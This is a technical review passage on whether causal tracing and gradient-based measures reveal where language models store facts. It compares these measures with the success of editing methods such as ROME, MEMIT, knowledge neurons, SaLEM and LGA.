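The erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is should be especially useful for removing it. MEMIT and one form of fine-tuning changed five layers, the same number that the trace restored, but the relation was no stronger overall than for single-layer edits.

Fact forcing with fine-tuning showed the clearest positive relation between tracing results and editing success. This makes sense because it trains the weights to do what a restoration run does by changing activations directly. But fact forcing has little practical use, and even here, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

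These results are strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit for each fact. They don't show whether tracing fails to find the weights that store a fact or whether an editor doesn't need to change those weights.

### Overriding a fact from another layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. Suppose a model is asked where the Space Needle is, and the MLP blocks at layers 8, 12 and 16 add 1, 3 and 1 to the logit for "Seattle" minus the logit for "Paris", for a total of 5. If an edit makes some other block contribute −8, the total becomes −3 and the model answers "Paris", even if that block stored nothing about the Space Needle before the edit.

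In this example, layer 12 contributes the most, but removing its contribution would still leave a difference of 2 in favour of Seattle. An edit at layer 12 therefore has to override the other two layers as well. Wherever the edit is made, the unchanged blocks still supply information about Seattle.

Real layers don't simply add up like this, because later blocks respond to what earlier ones write. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the wide range of successful layers puzzling. They cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues to argue that swapping layers arbitrarily greatly damages a transformer. Meng and colleagues cite the same work for nearly the opposite point, that the order of layers can change with little effect, to support their conjecture that any middle layer could hold a fact.

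### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a layer that contributed nothing to a fact could still give an edit what it needs. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | *x* | 0 | *x* |
| Weight to the output | 0 | 2 | 1 |

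Neuron 1 carries the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is always inactive, or dormant. The network uses only neuron 3.

Suppose *x* is 1, and an experimenter patches in part of the activation from a run where *x* is 3. The patch changes only the sum of neurons 1 and 2, raising it from 1 to its value in the second run, 3, by adding 1 to each of them. The activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. The patch does this without changing neuron 3, the only neuron that normally carries the number to the output.

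Something similar can happen in an MLP block. The second matrix in GPT-2 small turns 3,072 neuron activations into a vector with 768 entries, so at least three quarters of the directions in which the activations can vary have no effect on its output. Those directions may still distinguish the Space Needle from other buildings. A rank-one edit can make the matrix use this information to produce a vector that leads to "Paris". This requires only that the subject's name has reached the layer in some form.

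Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. For each edit, they changed the neuron activations along a single direction to imitate the edit's effect. In layers 20 to 35, these imitations closely matched ROME in how likely they made the new answer and in how much they disturbed the layer's output overall. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the original matrix ignores, all the rewrite scores fell below 0.001, so the imitations depended almost entirely on that part.

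This is good evidence that a rank-one edit can succeed without using what a layer already does. It is less direct evidence about ROME at its best layer, because the close match begins at layer 20, while generality peaked at layer 18. The measures also left out rewordings and facts that follow from the edit.

An edit that works through a dormant pathway can still be valid, since an edit is meant to change the model. But its success doesn't show that the edited layer stored the old fact.

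### When a better edit removes the difference

The quality of the edit can also determine whether a location seems special. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show this for truthfulness rather than for individual facts. They chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones.

Wang and Veitch first shifted the heads' outputs by the average difference between true and false answers. This worked much better on the chosen heads than on 16 random ones, which seems to show that the chosen heads encode truthfulness. They then used training to search for the best change to the same heads' outputs. With these optimised changes, editing the random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and both worked about as well as editing all the heads.

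Five of 24 randomly chosen heads each matched the best result on their own, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Wang and Veitch conclude that none of these heads can be the behaviour's unique location, since each of them can control it.

The same may apply to ROME's near-perfect scores. ROME optimises a new value for each layer, so it can compensate for a poor choice of layer. A weaker editor might have produced larger differences between layers, but these would have been partly due to the editor's limits.

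### Masked diffusion models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in a different kind of language model. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks in place of the answer and fills them in over several steps, and every token can attend to the whole text. The paper located facts in two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with causal tracing and two other methods.

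One of these was a gradient method. It multiplied each MLP output by the gradient of the right answer's log-probability and averaged the absolute values over many facts. Without the absolute values, this is attribution patching with zero as the replacement activation. The other method actually set the MLP outputs to zero, ten layers at a time. To find the best layers for editing, the study moved a four-layer MEMIT edit through each model at the subject's last token. The table gives the rank correlation of each set of results with causal tracing across layers:

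| Compared with causal tracing | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Setting MLP outputs to zero | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The gradient method agreed well with tracing in both models, which supports using it to find the general region where recall happens. However, the curves are smooth because the scores are averaged over many facts and neighbouring ten-layer windows share nine layers. High correlations between smooth curves don't show that the gradient estimates are accurate for individual facts.

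In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest traces were also the best to edit. In Dream, tracing effects fell after the early and middle layers, but edits kept working across a much wider range. The correlation of 0.33 means that many layers with weak traces were also good places to edit, not that tracing led to bad layers. If many layers work about equally well, small differences can determine their ranking.

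The best token to edit can also differ from the one that tracing finds. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the tracing effect was strongest at the subject's first token. Edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the subject's last token and 65% at the first token after the subject.

The study therefore chose its layers by trying edits directly on 500 facts. The best four-layer window was layers 4 to 7 in both LLaDA and Dream. In two ordinary models of similar size, the best window was layers 1 to 4 (LLaMA-3) and layers 7 to 10 (Qwen2.5). Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights, so even closely related models can have different best windows.

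Tracing can still improve on an arbitrary default choice of layers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* tested a MEND-style editor on Gemma3, first in the last three layers and then in the layers with the strongest traces. Editing the traced layers raised the main generality score only from 93.09 to 93.33, but it raised a harder generality score from 70.90 to 75.01. The harder locality score fell from 19.83 to 17.43.

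### Editing the components that look facts up

So far, an edit has counted as successful if the model gives the new answer to the prompt or a close rewording. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used harder tests in *Mechanistic Unlearning* and found that location mattered a great deal. They argue that causal tracing and attribution patching choose the wrong components because both measure only the effect on the final answer, which favours components that extract the answer and prepare it for output. If an edit changes those components but not the earlier lookup, the old fact remains in the model, and a different question may bring it out.

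Guo and colleagues worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their main task was to change the sport each model associates with 16 or 64 athletes, using data on 1,567 athletes in basketball, baseball and football. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the MLPs where accuracy rose quickly.

They then fine-tuned only the chosen components, with additional losses to preserve other facts and general language ability. The sets chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching, at random and by the lookup method all contained the same number of parameters. Two tests then went beyond the original prompt:

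- **Multiple choice.** The edited model had to pick the athlete's new sport from four options. Edits to the lookup layers beat all the others by more than 40 percentage points, and only they carried over to this format to any meaningful extent.
- **Relearning.** Guo and colleagues retrained the edited model on the original sports of half the athletes, then asked about the other half. This brought back up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

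The retraining data in the relearning test contain nothing about the athletes in the second half, so if their old sports return, the edit must have left much of the information in place. After edits based on output tracing, classifiers trained on the activations could also still recover the original sport almost perfectly in early layers. This result is less independent than the others, because Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of classifier to choose the lookup layers.

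The advantage varied between tasks. When Guo and colleagues reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf, most choices of components worked about equally well, though the lookup layers did slightly better on multiple choice. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions and relatively well to rewordings. Retraining recovered almost nothing after any of the CounterFact edits, so the relearning test could not distinguish between the methods.

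CounterFact's answers are too varied for a classifier, so Guo and colleagues chose the lookup layers differently. They first found the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLPs with the largest effect through those components. This method still uses changes in the output, so it may be more useful to distinguish direct from indirect effects than to separate methods by whether they use the output.

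Guo and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, although Guo and colleagues present their study as a reply. They also found that edits based on output tracing were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. They chose one set of components for a group of facts, so they did not test whether differences between individual facts show where to edit each one. Their results show that a success rate on the original prompt can hide large differences between locations.

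### Facts with a known location

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which weights store a fact, so when a localisation method fails, it is hard to tell whether the method or its premise is wrong. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing in advance where the facts will be stored. They continued training two existing OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on personal details of 1,200 fictional people.

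They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the model. Training text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Ordinary text could still change all the weights. Three of the groups supplied the facts to delete, such as phone numbers and birth cities, and the other three supplied facts to keep.

Boglioni and colleagues found that current methods for removing knowledge did well when judged only by the models' answers. But the methods were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks designed to recover the deleted knowledge often succeeded. A simple gradient-based method aimed at the right weights removed the knowledge effectively and resisted the attacks much better.

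This supports the premise that it helps to change a fact where it is stored, at least for deletion. But the set-up makes precise deletion easier than usual, because the facts to delete and the facts to keep occupy separate weights. In an ordinary model, the facts that the Space Needle and Pike Place Market are in Seattle may share many weights, so removing one could damage the other even if the edit changed exactly the weights that store it.

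## What a large gradient does and does not say about where a fact is stored

Boglioni and colleagues knew which weights held their fictional people's details because they had assigned those weights themselves. For a fact that an ordinary model picked up in training, a tempting shortcut is to run one backward pass and look for the layer with the largest gradient. "Largest" usually refers to the norm, which is the length of the gradient. For an activation gradient *g* and a weight gradient *G*, the norms are

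‖*g*‖ = √(Σᵢ *g*ᵢ²)

‖*G*‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ *G*ᵢⱼ²)

The gradients *g* and *G* are both rates of change. If an activation moves a short distance ε, the output measure changes by at most about ε‖*g*‖, and only a move straight along the gradient changes it that much. If a weight matrix moves a short distance ε, the loss falls by at most about ε‖*G*‖. A large norm therefore means that a small change in the right direction at that place would have a large effect on the output. Places that do not store the fact can also be this sensitive, and the gradient can be close to zero where the fact is stored.

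### The change that the norm leaves out

Attribution patching takes the dot product of the gradient and the patch difference *d*, which one can also write as

estimated effect = *g* · *d* = ‖*g*‖ ‖*d*‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The norm of the gradient is only one of these three factors. The others can reverse a ranking:

| | Gradient | Patch difference | Gradient norm | Estimated effect |
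|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | (2.0, 0) | (0, 5) | 2.0 | 0 |
| Site B | (0.1, 0) | (10, 0) | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Site A's gradient norm is 20 times as large as site B's, but patching site A has no first-order effect because its patch difference is perpendicular to its gradient. Near-perpendicular vectors are common in large models. In GPT-J, whose running vectors have 4,096 entries, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/64.

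The gradient norm also doesn't measure how much a layer contributes. In an earlier example, the MLP blocks at layers 8, 12 and 16 added 1, 3 and 1 to the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris". If the blocks' outputs simply add up, the logit difference has the same gradient with respect to each output, including that of a fourth block that contributes nothing, so all four norms are equal.

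In a real model the gradients differ, but the backward pass still computes each activation's gradient from the layers that come after it. The weights that produced the activation affect this gradient only indirectly, through the values they pass on. An activation's gradient therefore mostly reflects how later layers would respond to a change at that site.

### Facts the model is sure of

The loss has a further problem, which comes from its gradient at the output. For the negative log-probability, Katz and colleagues give the gradient with respect to the logit of token *k* as

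δₖ = *p*ₖ − 1 if *k* is the desired answer

δₖ = *p*ₖ otherwise

where *p*ₖ is the token's probability. This is the prediction minus the target, and it shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of the desired answer.

On the Space Needle prompt, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. If the desired answer is "Seattle", its entry in δ is −0.077 and the other entries add up to 0.077, so the norm of δ is between 0.077 and 0.109. If the desired answer is instead "Paris", with a probability of 0.001, the entry for "Paris" is −0.999, the entry for "Seattle" is 0.923, and the norm is about 1.36. The norm is 12 to 18 times as large for "Paris" as for "Seattle", even though the model and prompt are the same. If the probability of "Seattle" were 0.9999, the norm for "Seattle" would be at most 0.00014.

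The backward pass multiplies the output error δ by derivatives that don't depend on the desired answer, so a tiny error makes the gradients tiny throughout the model. All else being equal, the better a model predicts a fact, the smaller the gradients of that fact's loss.

Gradient norms are especially unsuitable for comparing facts with one another because they scale with the model's output error. For a single fact, a smaller overall error shrinks every layer's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking of layers doesn't change. But if a researcher averages norms over many facts, the facts to which the model assigns the lowest probability dominate the average. The output error for a fact with a probability of 0.5 is about 50 times as large as for one with a probability of 0.99.

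Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, encountered vanishing gradients when they studied how language models choose German definite articles, such as "der" and "die". They trained a small network called GRADIEND, which compresses a weight gradient into a single number and expands that number into a weight change that favours a different article. An earlier version of the method used the gradient for the correct article as its input. The models often gave the correct article such a high probability that this gradient was close to zero, which made training unstable. Drechsel and colleagues therefore switched to the gradient for a wrong article, which gave a stronger signal because the models assigned that article a lower probability.

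The gradient was small because the models had learned well which article to use. Articles are a matter of grammar, but the same formula applies to "Seattle".

Using the logit difference as the output measure avoids this problem, because its gradient is 1 with respect to the right answer's logit and −1 with respect to the wrong one's, however confident the model is. But it doesn't solve the other problems with norms.

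### Layers with different scales

For one token, the weight gradient is the outer product δ*u*ᵀ of the layer's output error and its input, so its norm is

‖δ*u*ᵀ‖ = ‖δ‖ ‖*u*‖

In the earlier example, the error (3, −1) has norm √10 and the input (1, 2) has norm √5. The norm of the gradient matrix is the product of the two, √50. A layer can therefore have a large weight gradient because its input is large or because the error backpropagated to it is large, even if the layer contains nothing about the fact.

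Weight-gradient norms can change even when the model's outputs do not. If we multiply the first matrix of a ReLU MLP block by 10 and divide the second by 10, the neurons' activations become ten times as large, but the second matrix cancels this exactly. The gradient of the second matrix becomes ten times as large because its input does, and the gradient of the first becomes a tenth as large. Someone locating facts by these norms would conclude that the facts had moved from the first matrix towards the second. But each neuron's activation times its gradient stays the same, because the activation grows tenfold and the gradient shrinks tenfold.

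The error also reaches layers that played no part in producing the answer. Katz and colleagues point out that the error vector from the output can skip back to earlier layers along the running vector's additive path, so it contributes to the gradient of every MLP. The error vector is a weighted sum of token embeddings, dominated by the embedding of the desired answer. When someone edits the Space Needle's location to Paris, much of each layer's gradient therefore reflects the embedding of "Paris", regardless of what that layer stored before.

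On ordinary text, a layer's gradient norm can depend strongly on its position in the model. In *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) computed each layer's share of the squared weight-gradient norm on web text. The share peaked sharply at the output matrix, which turns the final vector into logits. In OLMo-32B, the squared norm there was 27.8 times that of the average transformer layer, so the norm was about five times as large. They also derive a lower bound on this ratio that grows with the model's depth, provided that activations keep a stable size and the error doesn't grow as it passes backwards.

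A search for the largest weight gradient would therefore lead to the output matrix on almost any text. The profile of gradient norms across layers also hardly changed when Ran and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning on three different kinds of data. This is some evidence that the norms don't track where a model puts new information, although fine-tuning may have added too little to alter the profile. Ran and colleagues use these gradients to find training examples that influenced an answer. They note that this depends on how similar two examples' gradients are, and that magnitude alone is not enough.

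### Maps of integrated gradients

Meng and colleagues compared gradient norms with causal tracing on a few factual prompts about people, a company and a brand. They computed integrated gradients in 50 steps for every running vector, MLP output and attention output, and plotted the norms. Causal tracing on the same prompts showed strong effects for the middle MLPs at the subject's last token. The gradient maps were scattered and didn't show the importance of that token or the role of the middle MLPs. Meng and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients are very sensitive to local features but don't give the same insight into the model's overall logic.

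Meng and colleagues' comparison of gradient-norm maps with causal tracing maps is the most direct evidence on factual prompts that gradient norms can miss what causal tracing finds. But the evidence is weak because they compared the maps by eye, on a handful of prompts, without a measure of agreement.

Using the norm may explain much of the scatter. Integrated gradients usually multiply each entry's average gradient by the change in that entry, then sum the signed products to get the effect of the whole change. If the products are (3, −3) at one site and (1, 1) at another, their sums are 0 and 2, so only the second site has an effect. But their norms are 4.2 and 1.4, so the norm wrongly ranks the first site higher because it hides the cancellation. Taking the norm of the average gradient alone also leaves out how far the activation moved.

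As a result, a map of gradient norms can show large values at tokens before the subject, where a causal trace must show no effect because the noise doesn't change the activations there.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation, instead of taking the gradient's norm, seems to help. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, this product identified the same token and layers as causal tracing. That study used other models and averaged over many facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the norm with the product. Still, it suggests that the scattered maps give much more reason to distrust gradient norms than to distrust gradients in general.

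### Knowledge neurons

The best-known attempt to find stored facts with gradients doesn't use norms. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, scored individual MLP neurons in BERT-base, a model that fills in blanks, on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". If *a* is a neuron's activation at the blank and *P* is the probability of the right answer, the score is

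score = *a* × average of ∂*P*/∂*a* as the activation goes from 0 to *a*

With enough integration steps, the score equals the probability with the neuron on minus the probability with it off. It therefore estimates the effect of patching the neuron's activation to zero, including the sign and size of that effect.

Dai and colleagues must have taken a shortcut, because they report an average of only 13.3 seconds per fact. BERT-base has 36,864 MLP neurons at the blank, so scaling each one separately in 20 steps on nine prompts would take 6.6 million gradients. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together would take only 2,160, which fits the reported time much better. But then, as with EAP-IG, each neuron's score would no longer equal the effect of switching it off alone.

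To find the neurons for a fact, Dai and colleagues first kept those with at least a fifth of the top score on each prompt. They then kept only the neurons that appeared for most wordings of the fact, to remove any that respond to one wording's grammar. They began by requiring 70% of the wordings and adjusted this threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons was between two and five. They ended up with an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Because they chose the thresholds to get a number in this range, the result doesn't show that BERT needs only about four neurons to store a fact.

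The interventions are better evidence:

| Test | Knowledge neurons | Comparison neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the right answer's probability, neurons off | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the right answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Edits after which the new answer came first | 34.4% | 0.0% |

The first two tests used the neurons with the highest activations for comparison, which is a demanding control. The gradient added information about which active neurons mattered. But switching off the knowledge neurons still left the right answer with, on average, about 71% of its original probability, so either most of what produced the answer was elsewhere in the model or other components compensated.

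Dai and colleagues also checked which texts activate the neurons. Two neurons for Ireland's capital had average activations of 6.36 and 5.77 on sentences that call Dublin the capital, but only 1.27 on one that calls it an iconic destination in Ireland. Across all facts, the average was 0.485 on texts that mention both subject and answer, and 0.019 on texts found by searching for the subject alone. However, the blanked-out word that the model had to predict was the answer in the first group and a random word in the second, which may explain part of the difference.

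The editing test is less informative than it looks. Dai and colleagues took the value vector of each selected neuron, subtracted the old answer's embedding and added eight times the new one's. This changes the MLP block's output by

activation × (8 × new embedding − old embedding)

The same edit does almost nothing at a neuron that is barely active. This test used random neurons for comparison, and the edit may have failed at many of them for that reason alone. Highly active neurons with low gradient scores would have been a better control. Even if the edit had failed there too, an edit that succeeds by writing the new answer's embedding into the output would not show that the neuron stored the old answer.

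The method did poorly when Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL with CounterFact. The overall score in the table is the harmonic mean of the other three scores.

| Editor | Overall | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 35.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing the knowledge neurons increased by only 6.5 percentage points the share of edited prompts on which the new object was more probable than the true one. It also damaged neighbouring facts more than ROME did. Poor tuning may partly explain the weak result, because Meng and colleagues used another group's reimplementation with its default settings, on a kind of model that Dai and colleagues had not designed the method for.

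But other tests point the same way. Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86% for knowledge-neuron edits in two other models. In their own grammar experiments, they switched off the neurons that the method had found for singular and plural words like "this" and "these". The probabilities shifted in the expected direction, but at most 5.2% of the model's choices changed. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that isn't grammatically plural but often occurs with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons contain a high concentration of information, but that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

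### Memorised paragraphs

The most favourable evidence for weight-gradient size comes from whole paragraphs that a model can recite. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small 12-layer model. They gave it the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. It reproduced them exactly for 442 passages, which they counted as memorised. The non-memorised group consisted of 12,422 passages where the model made a mistake within the first 11 tokens of its continuation.

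They computed the loss on the second half of each passage and took its gradient with respect to the weights. They scored each part of each layer by the largest absolute value in its gradient. Unlike the norm, this score doesn't combine all the entries, but like the norm, it discards the gradient's direction and depends on the scale of the layer's inputs and errors.

The gradients of the non-memorised passages were larger overall, as expected from the formula for the output error. If a large gradient meant storage, the passages the model can't recite would seem to be the best stored. The memorised passages differed in having a larger share of their gradient in the lower layers. The paper's abstract describes these gradients as larger in the lower layers, while one figure caption describes them as smaller there. The results for partly memorised passages support the interpretation that the share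 is larger, rather than the absolute size. As the model reproduced more of a passage, the gradients became smaller overall and shifted smoothly towards the lower layers.

An invented example shows what the comparison adds:

| | Lower layers | Upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised passage | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Non-memorised passage | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Ratio | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The memorised passage's gradient is largest in the upper layers, but those layers also have larger gradients for the other passage, perhaps because of their scale. Dividing the memorised passage's gradient by the other passage's in each layer removes any factor that affects both equally, and the resulting ratio is largest in the lower layers.

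The comparison doesn't control for other differences between the two groups. The memorised passages in the paper's examples include newsletter sign-up notices, trademark statements and web code. Such text differs from ordinary prose in its words and predictability, and either could change the pattern of gradients. A stricter test would compare gradients on the same passages in two models, only one of which had memorised them.

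Stoehr and colleagues also tested whether changing the weights with the largest gradients could make the model forget a memorised passage. Their objective lowers the probability of that passage while keeping predictions on other passages close to the original. They changed only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps. This removed more of the memorised text than changing all the weights and did less damage to the other passages, whereas changing a random 0.1% didn't work.

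The failure of the random weights says little about storage. Stoehr and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves every selected weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. The change in the objective is then approximately

step size × sum of the absolute gradients of the selected weights

By construction, the weights with the largest gradients give the largest change of any set of the same size. They would therefore give a larger change than random weights on the first step for any text, memorised or not.

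The advantage over changing all the weights is more interesting, because calculus doesn't guarantee it. It suggests that a small set of weights can affect a memorised passage fairly selectively. But the other passages probably didn't influence which weights were chosen. The objective protects them with a KL divergence from the original model, and the gradient of that term is zero until a weight changes. In the objective as written, the first gradient therefore comes entirely from the memorised passage.

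The value matrix of an attention head in layer 1 stood out in several of the analyses. The head attends mostly to rare words, and its attention to a token has a correlation of −0.97 with the token's frequency in the training text. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might use a passage's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. If so, the weights with the most conspicuous gradients help recognise the passage, and the text itself could be stored elsewhere. Activation patching also pointed to other components.

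Neurons that contribute to one memorised text may also contribute to others. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises a benchmark by Chang and colleagues that included cases where the true location was known. In that benchmark, localisation methods could find neurons that contributed to a memorised sequence, but removing those neurons often affected other memorised sequences too.

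All of this concerns long passages that a small model recites word for word, whereas a fact like the Space Needle's location can be worded in many ways. Still, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, cite the comparison between two gradients as a reason to use the gradients of both the old and the new answer when choosing which layer to edit to change a fact.

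## Choosing which layer to edit from weight gradients

A gradient can help choose which layer to edit even if it is a poor guide to where the fact is stored, because it only has to predict which layer will give the best edit. Testing every layer in GPT-2 XL takes 48 edits per fact, whereas a single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is almost useless for choosing the layer fact by fact, so a gradient would not have to be very accurate to improve on it.

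### One layer for every fact

Before proposing a gradient rule, Datta and colleagues tested how much the best layer to edit varies between facts. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with R-ROME, a variant of ROME that holds up better over repeated edits. For each fact in five datasets, they tried every layer and recorded the rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly given the tokens before them. They compared each fact's best layer with the layer that did best on average, which they call the golden layer. The table shows some of the results.

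| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 0.890 | 0.826 |
| LLaMA2-7B, WikiBio | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Gemma3-12B, zsRE | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | 0.930 | 0.854 |

In six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the difference was not statistically significant, and in most of the others it was small. The exceptions were GPT-2 XL and Gemma3-12B on WikiBio, where the fixed layer did worse by 6.4 and 7.6 percentage points. WikiBio edits give the model a long new sentence for a biography, so they are harder than edits that change a single name.

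The comparison favors choosing a layer for each fact, because it takes the best of dozens of results on the same edit being scored, and some of those results will be high by luck. This makes the fixed layer's performance more impressive. But if many layers give nearly perfect edits, a fixed layer can hardly do much worse than the best one.

The golden layer also depends on how the edit is measured. For GPT-2 XL on zsRE, it was layer 19 for rewrite accuracy, layer 17 for rewordings and layer 29 for questions whose answers follow from the new fact. It was layer 47 for leaving unrelated answers unchanged, because that is the last layer, where a change at the subject's tokens can no longer affect the answer.

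If one layer works for nearly every fact, researchers need to search for it only once per model, so a faster search matters less than it would if every fact needed its own. Datta and colleagues chose the layer using about a tenth of each dataset, which they call the proxy set, and tested on the rest. Trying 100 proxy edits from zsRE at each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers takes 4,800 edits. Their gradient rule was 30 to more than 60 times as fast as this kind of search.

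### The size of the new fact's gradient

*Correcting Language Model Outputs by Editing Salient Layers* (2024), by Mishra, Soliman and colleagues, introduced SaLEM (Salient Layers Editing Model), which uses only the gradient of the loss for the new answer to choose a layer. SaLEM takes the absolute value of every entry in the gradient, averages these values within each column of a weight matrix, then averages the columns within each layer. It edits the layer with the highest average. Taking absolute values discards the sign of every entry, and therefore the direction in which the weights would have to move.

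A plain norm also discards direction, but it squares the entries before adding them, so it gives more weight to a few large ones than SaLEM's mean absolute value does. SaLEM is therefore more likely to choose a layer whose gradient is spread over many weights. For example, if one layer's gradient is (4, 0, 0, 0) and another's is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), the norm chooses the first (4 versus 3) and SaLEM chooses the second (1.5 versus 1).

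SaLEM adapts a method for image classifiers from *Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021) by Levin, Borgnia and colleagues. They averaged the absolute gradients within each filter and found that shallow filters generally had larger values than deep ones. To correct for this, they subtracted each filter's average over a validation set and divided by its standard deviation, so a high score meant that the filter was more sensitive than usual on that image. In ResNet-50, switching off the 100 highest-scoring filters lowered the model's confidence in a wrong answer by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters.

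Mishra and colleagues' formulas omit this standardisation, so SaLEM may choose a layer whose gradients are large on any text. Finding one layer for all the edits would require standardising against gradients on ordinary text, because standardising against the other edits would give every layer an average score of zero.

### The inner product of two gradients

Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), which Datta and colleagues published in February 2026, compares the new answer's gradient with the old answer's. For each layer *L*, it computes

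score(*L*) = Σ *g*ₗ · *g*′ₗ

where *g*ₗ is the gradient of the loss for the old answer with respect to that layer's weights, *g*′ₗ is the same for the new answer, and the sum runs over the proxy edits. The layer with the highest score is the one to edit. The inner product keeps the angle between the two gradients as well as their lengths.

The formula comes from research on training data, where it estimates how learning one example affects another. A gradient step of size η on the new answer changes the old answer's loss by about −η *g* · *g*′.

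LGA also removes layers with outlying scores before choosing the highest-scoring layer that remains. If the middle half of the scores lies between 2 and 4, its usual setting accepts scores from 0 to 6 and rejects a layer that scores 9.

### Does the justification work?

Datta and colleagues argue that LGA favours layers where a small weight change is enough to install the new fact. Suppose the edit has to lower the new answer's loss by an amount *r*. To first order, the smallest weight change that does this has length

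*r* / ‖*g*′‖

An inner product can't exceed the product of the two norms, so ‖*g*′‖ is at least *g* · *g*′ / *G*, where *G* is the largest norm of the old answer's gradient in any layer. The smallest weight change is therefore no longer than

*r* *G* / (*g* · *g*′)

and a higher LGA score lowers this limit.

The derivation is correct, but it replaces a quantity that one can calculate exactly with a looser bound on it. If the aim is the smallest weight change, the first formula already gives the answer, which is to choose the layer with the largest norm of the new gradient. An invented example with *r* = 1 shows how the bound can point to the wrong layer:

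| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| New answer's gradient | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
| Old answer's gradient | (0.25, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| SaLEM score | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Norm of the new gradient | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| LGA score | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Smallest sufficient weight change | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| LGA's upper bound on that change | 2.0 | 0.67 |

LGA chooses layer B, although layer A needs the smaller change. De Cao and colleagues limited the size of weight changes and found that small changes can still be harmful.

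A bigger problem is that when the inner product is positive, a step towards the new answer also makes the old answer more likely. Yet Datta and colleagues include the old gradient partly to find layers where the edit can unlearn the old answer.

For a one-word answer, one would expect the inner product to be negative. In the two-neuron model, the gradient for "Paris" was (0.08, 4.01). The gradient for "Seattle" is (−0.02, −0.99), so the inner product is about −3.97, and learning "Paris" means unlearning "Seattle". The same holds for the logits of a full model. The inner product of the two output errors is

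Σ *p*ₖ² − *p*(old) − *p*(new)

and if the old answer is the model's top choice, this is never above −*p*(new). On the Space Needle prompt it would be about −0.07.

The sign can differ at earlier layers and for later tokens of a longer answer. If the loss also covers the words of the question, as the paper's notation suggests, both gradients contain the question's gradient, which adds its squared norm to the score. LGA would then partly measure how surprising the question is. If all the scores are negative, the bound no longer applies, and LGA picks the layer whose score is closest to zero, perhaps only because its gradients are small.

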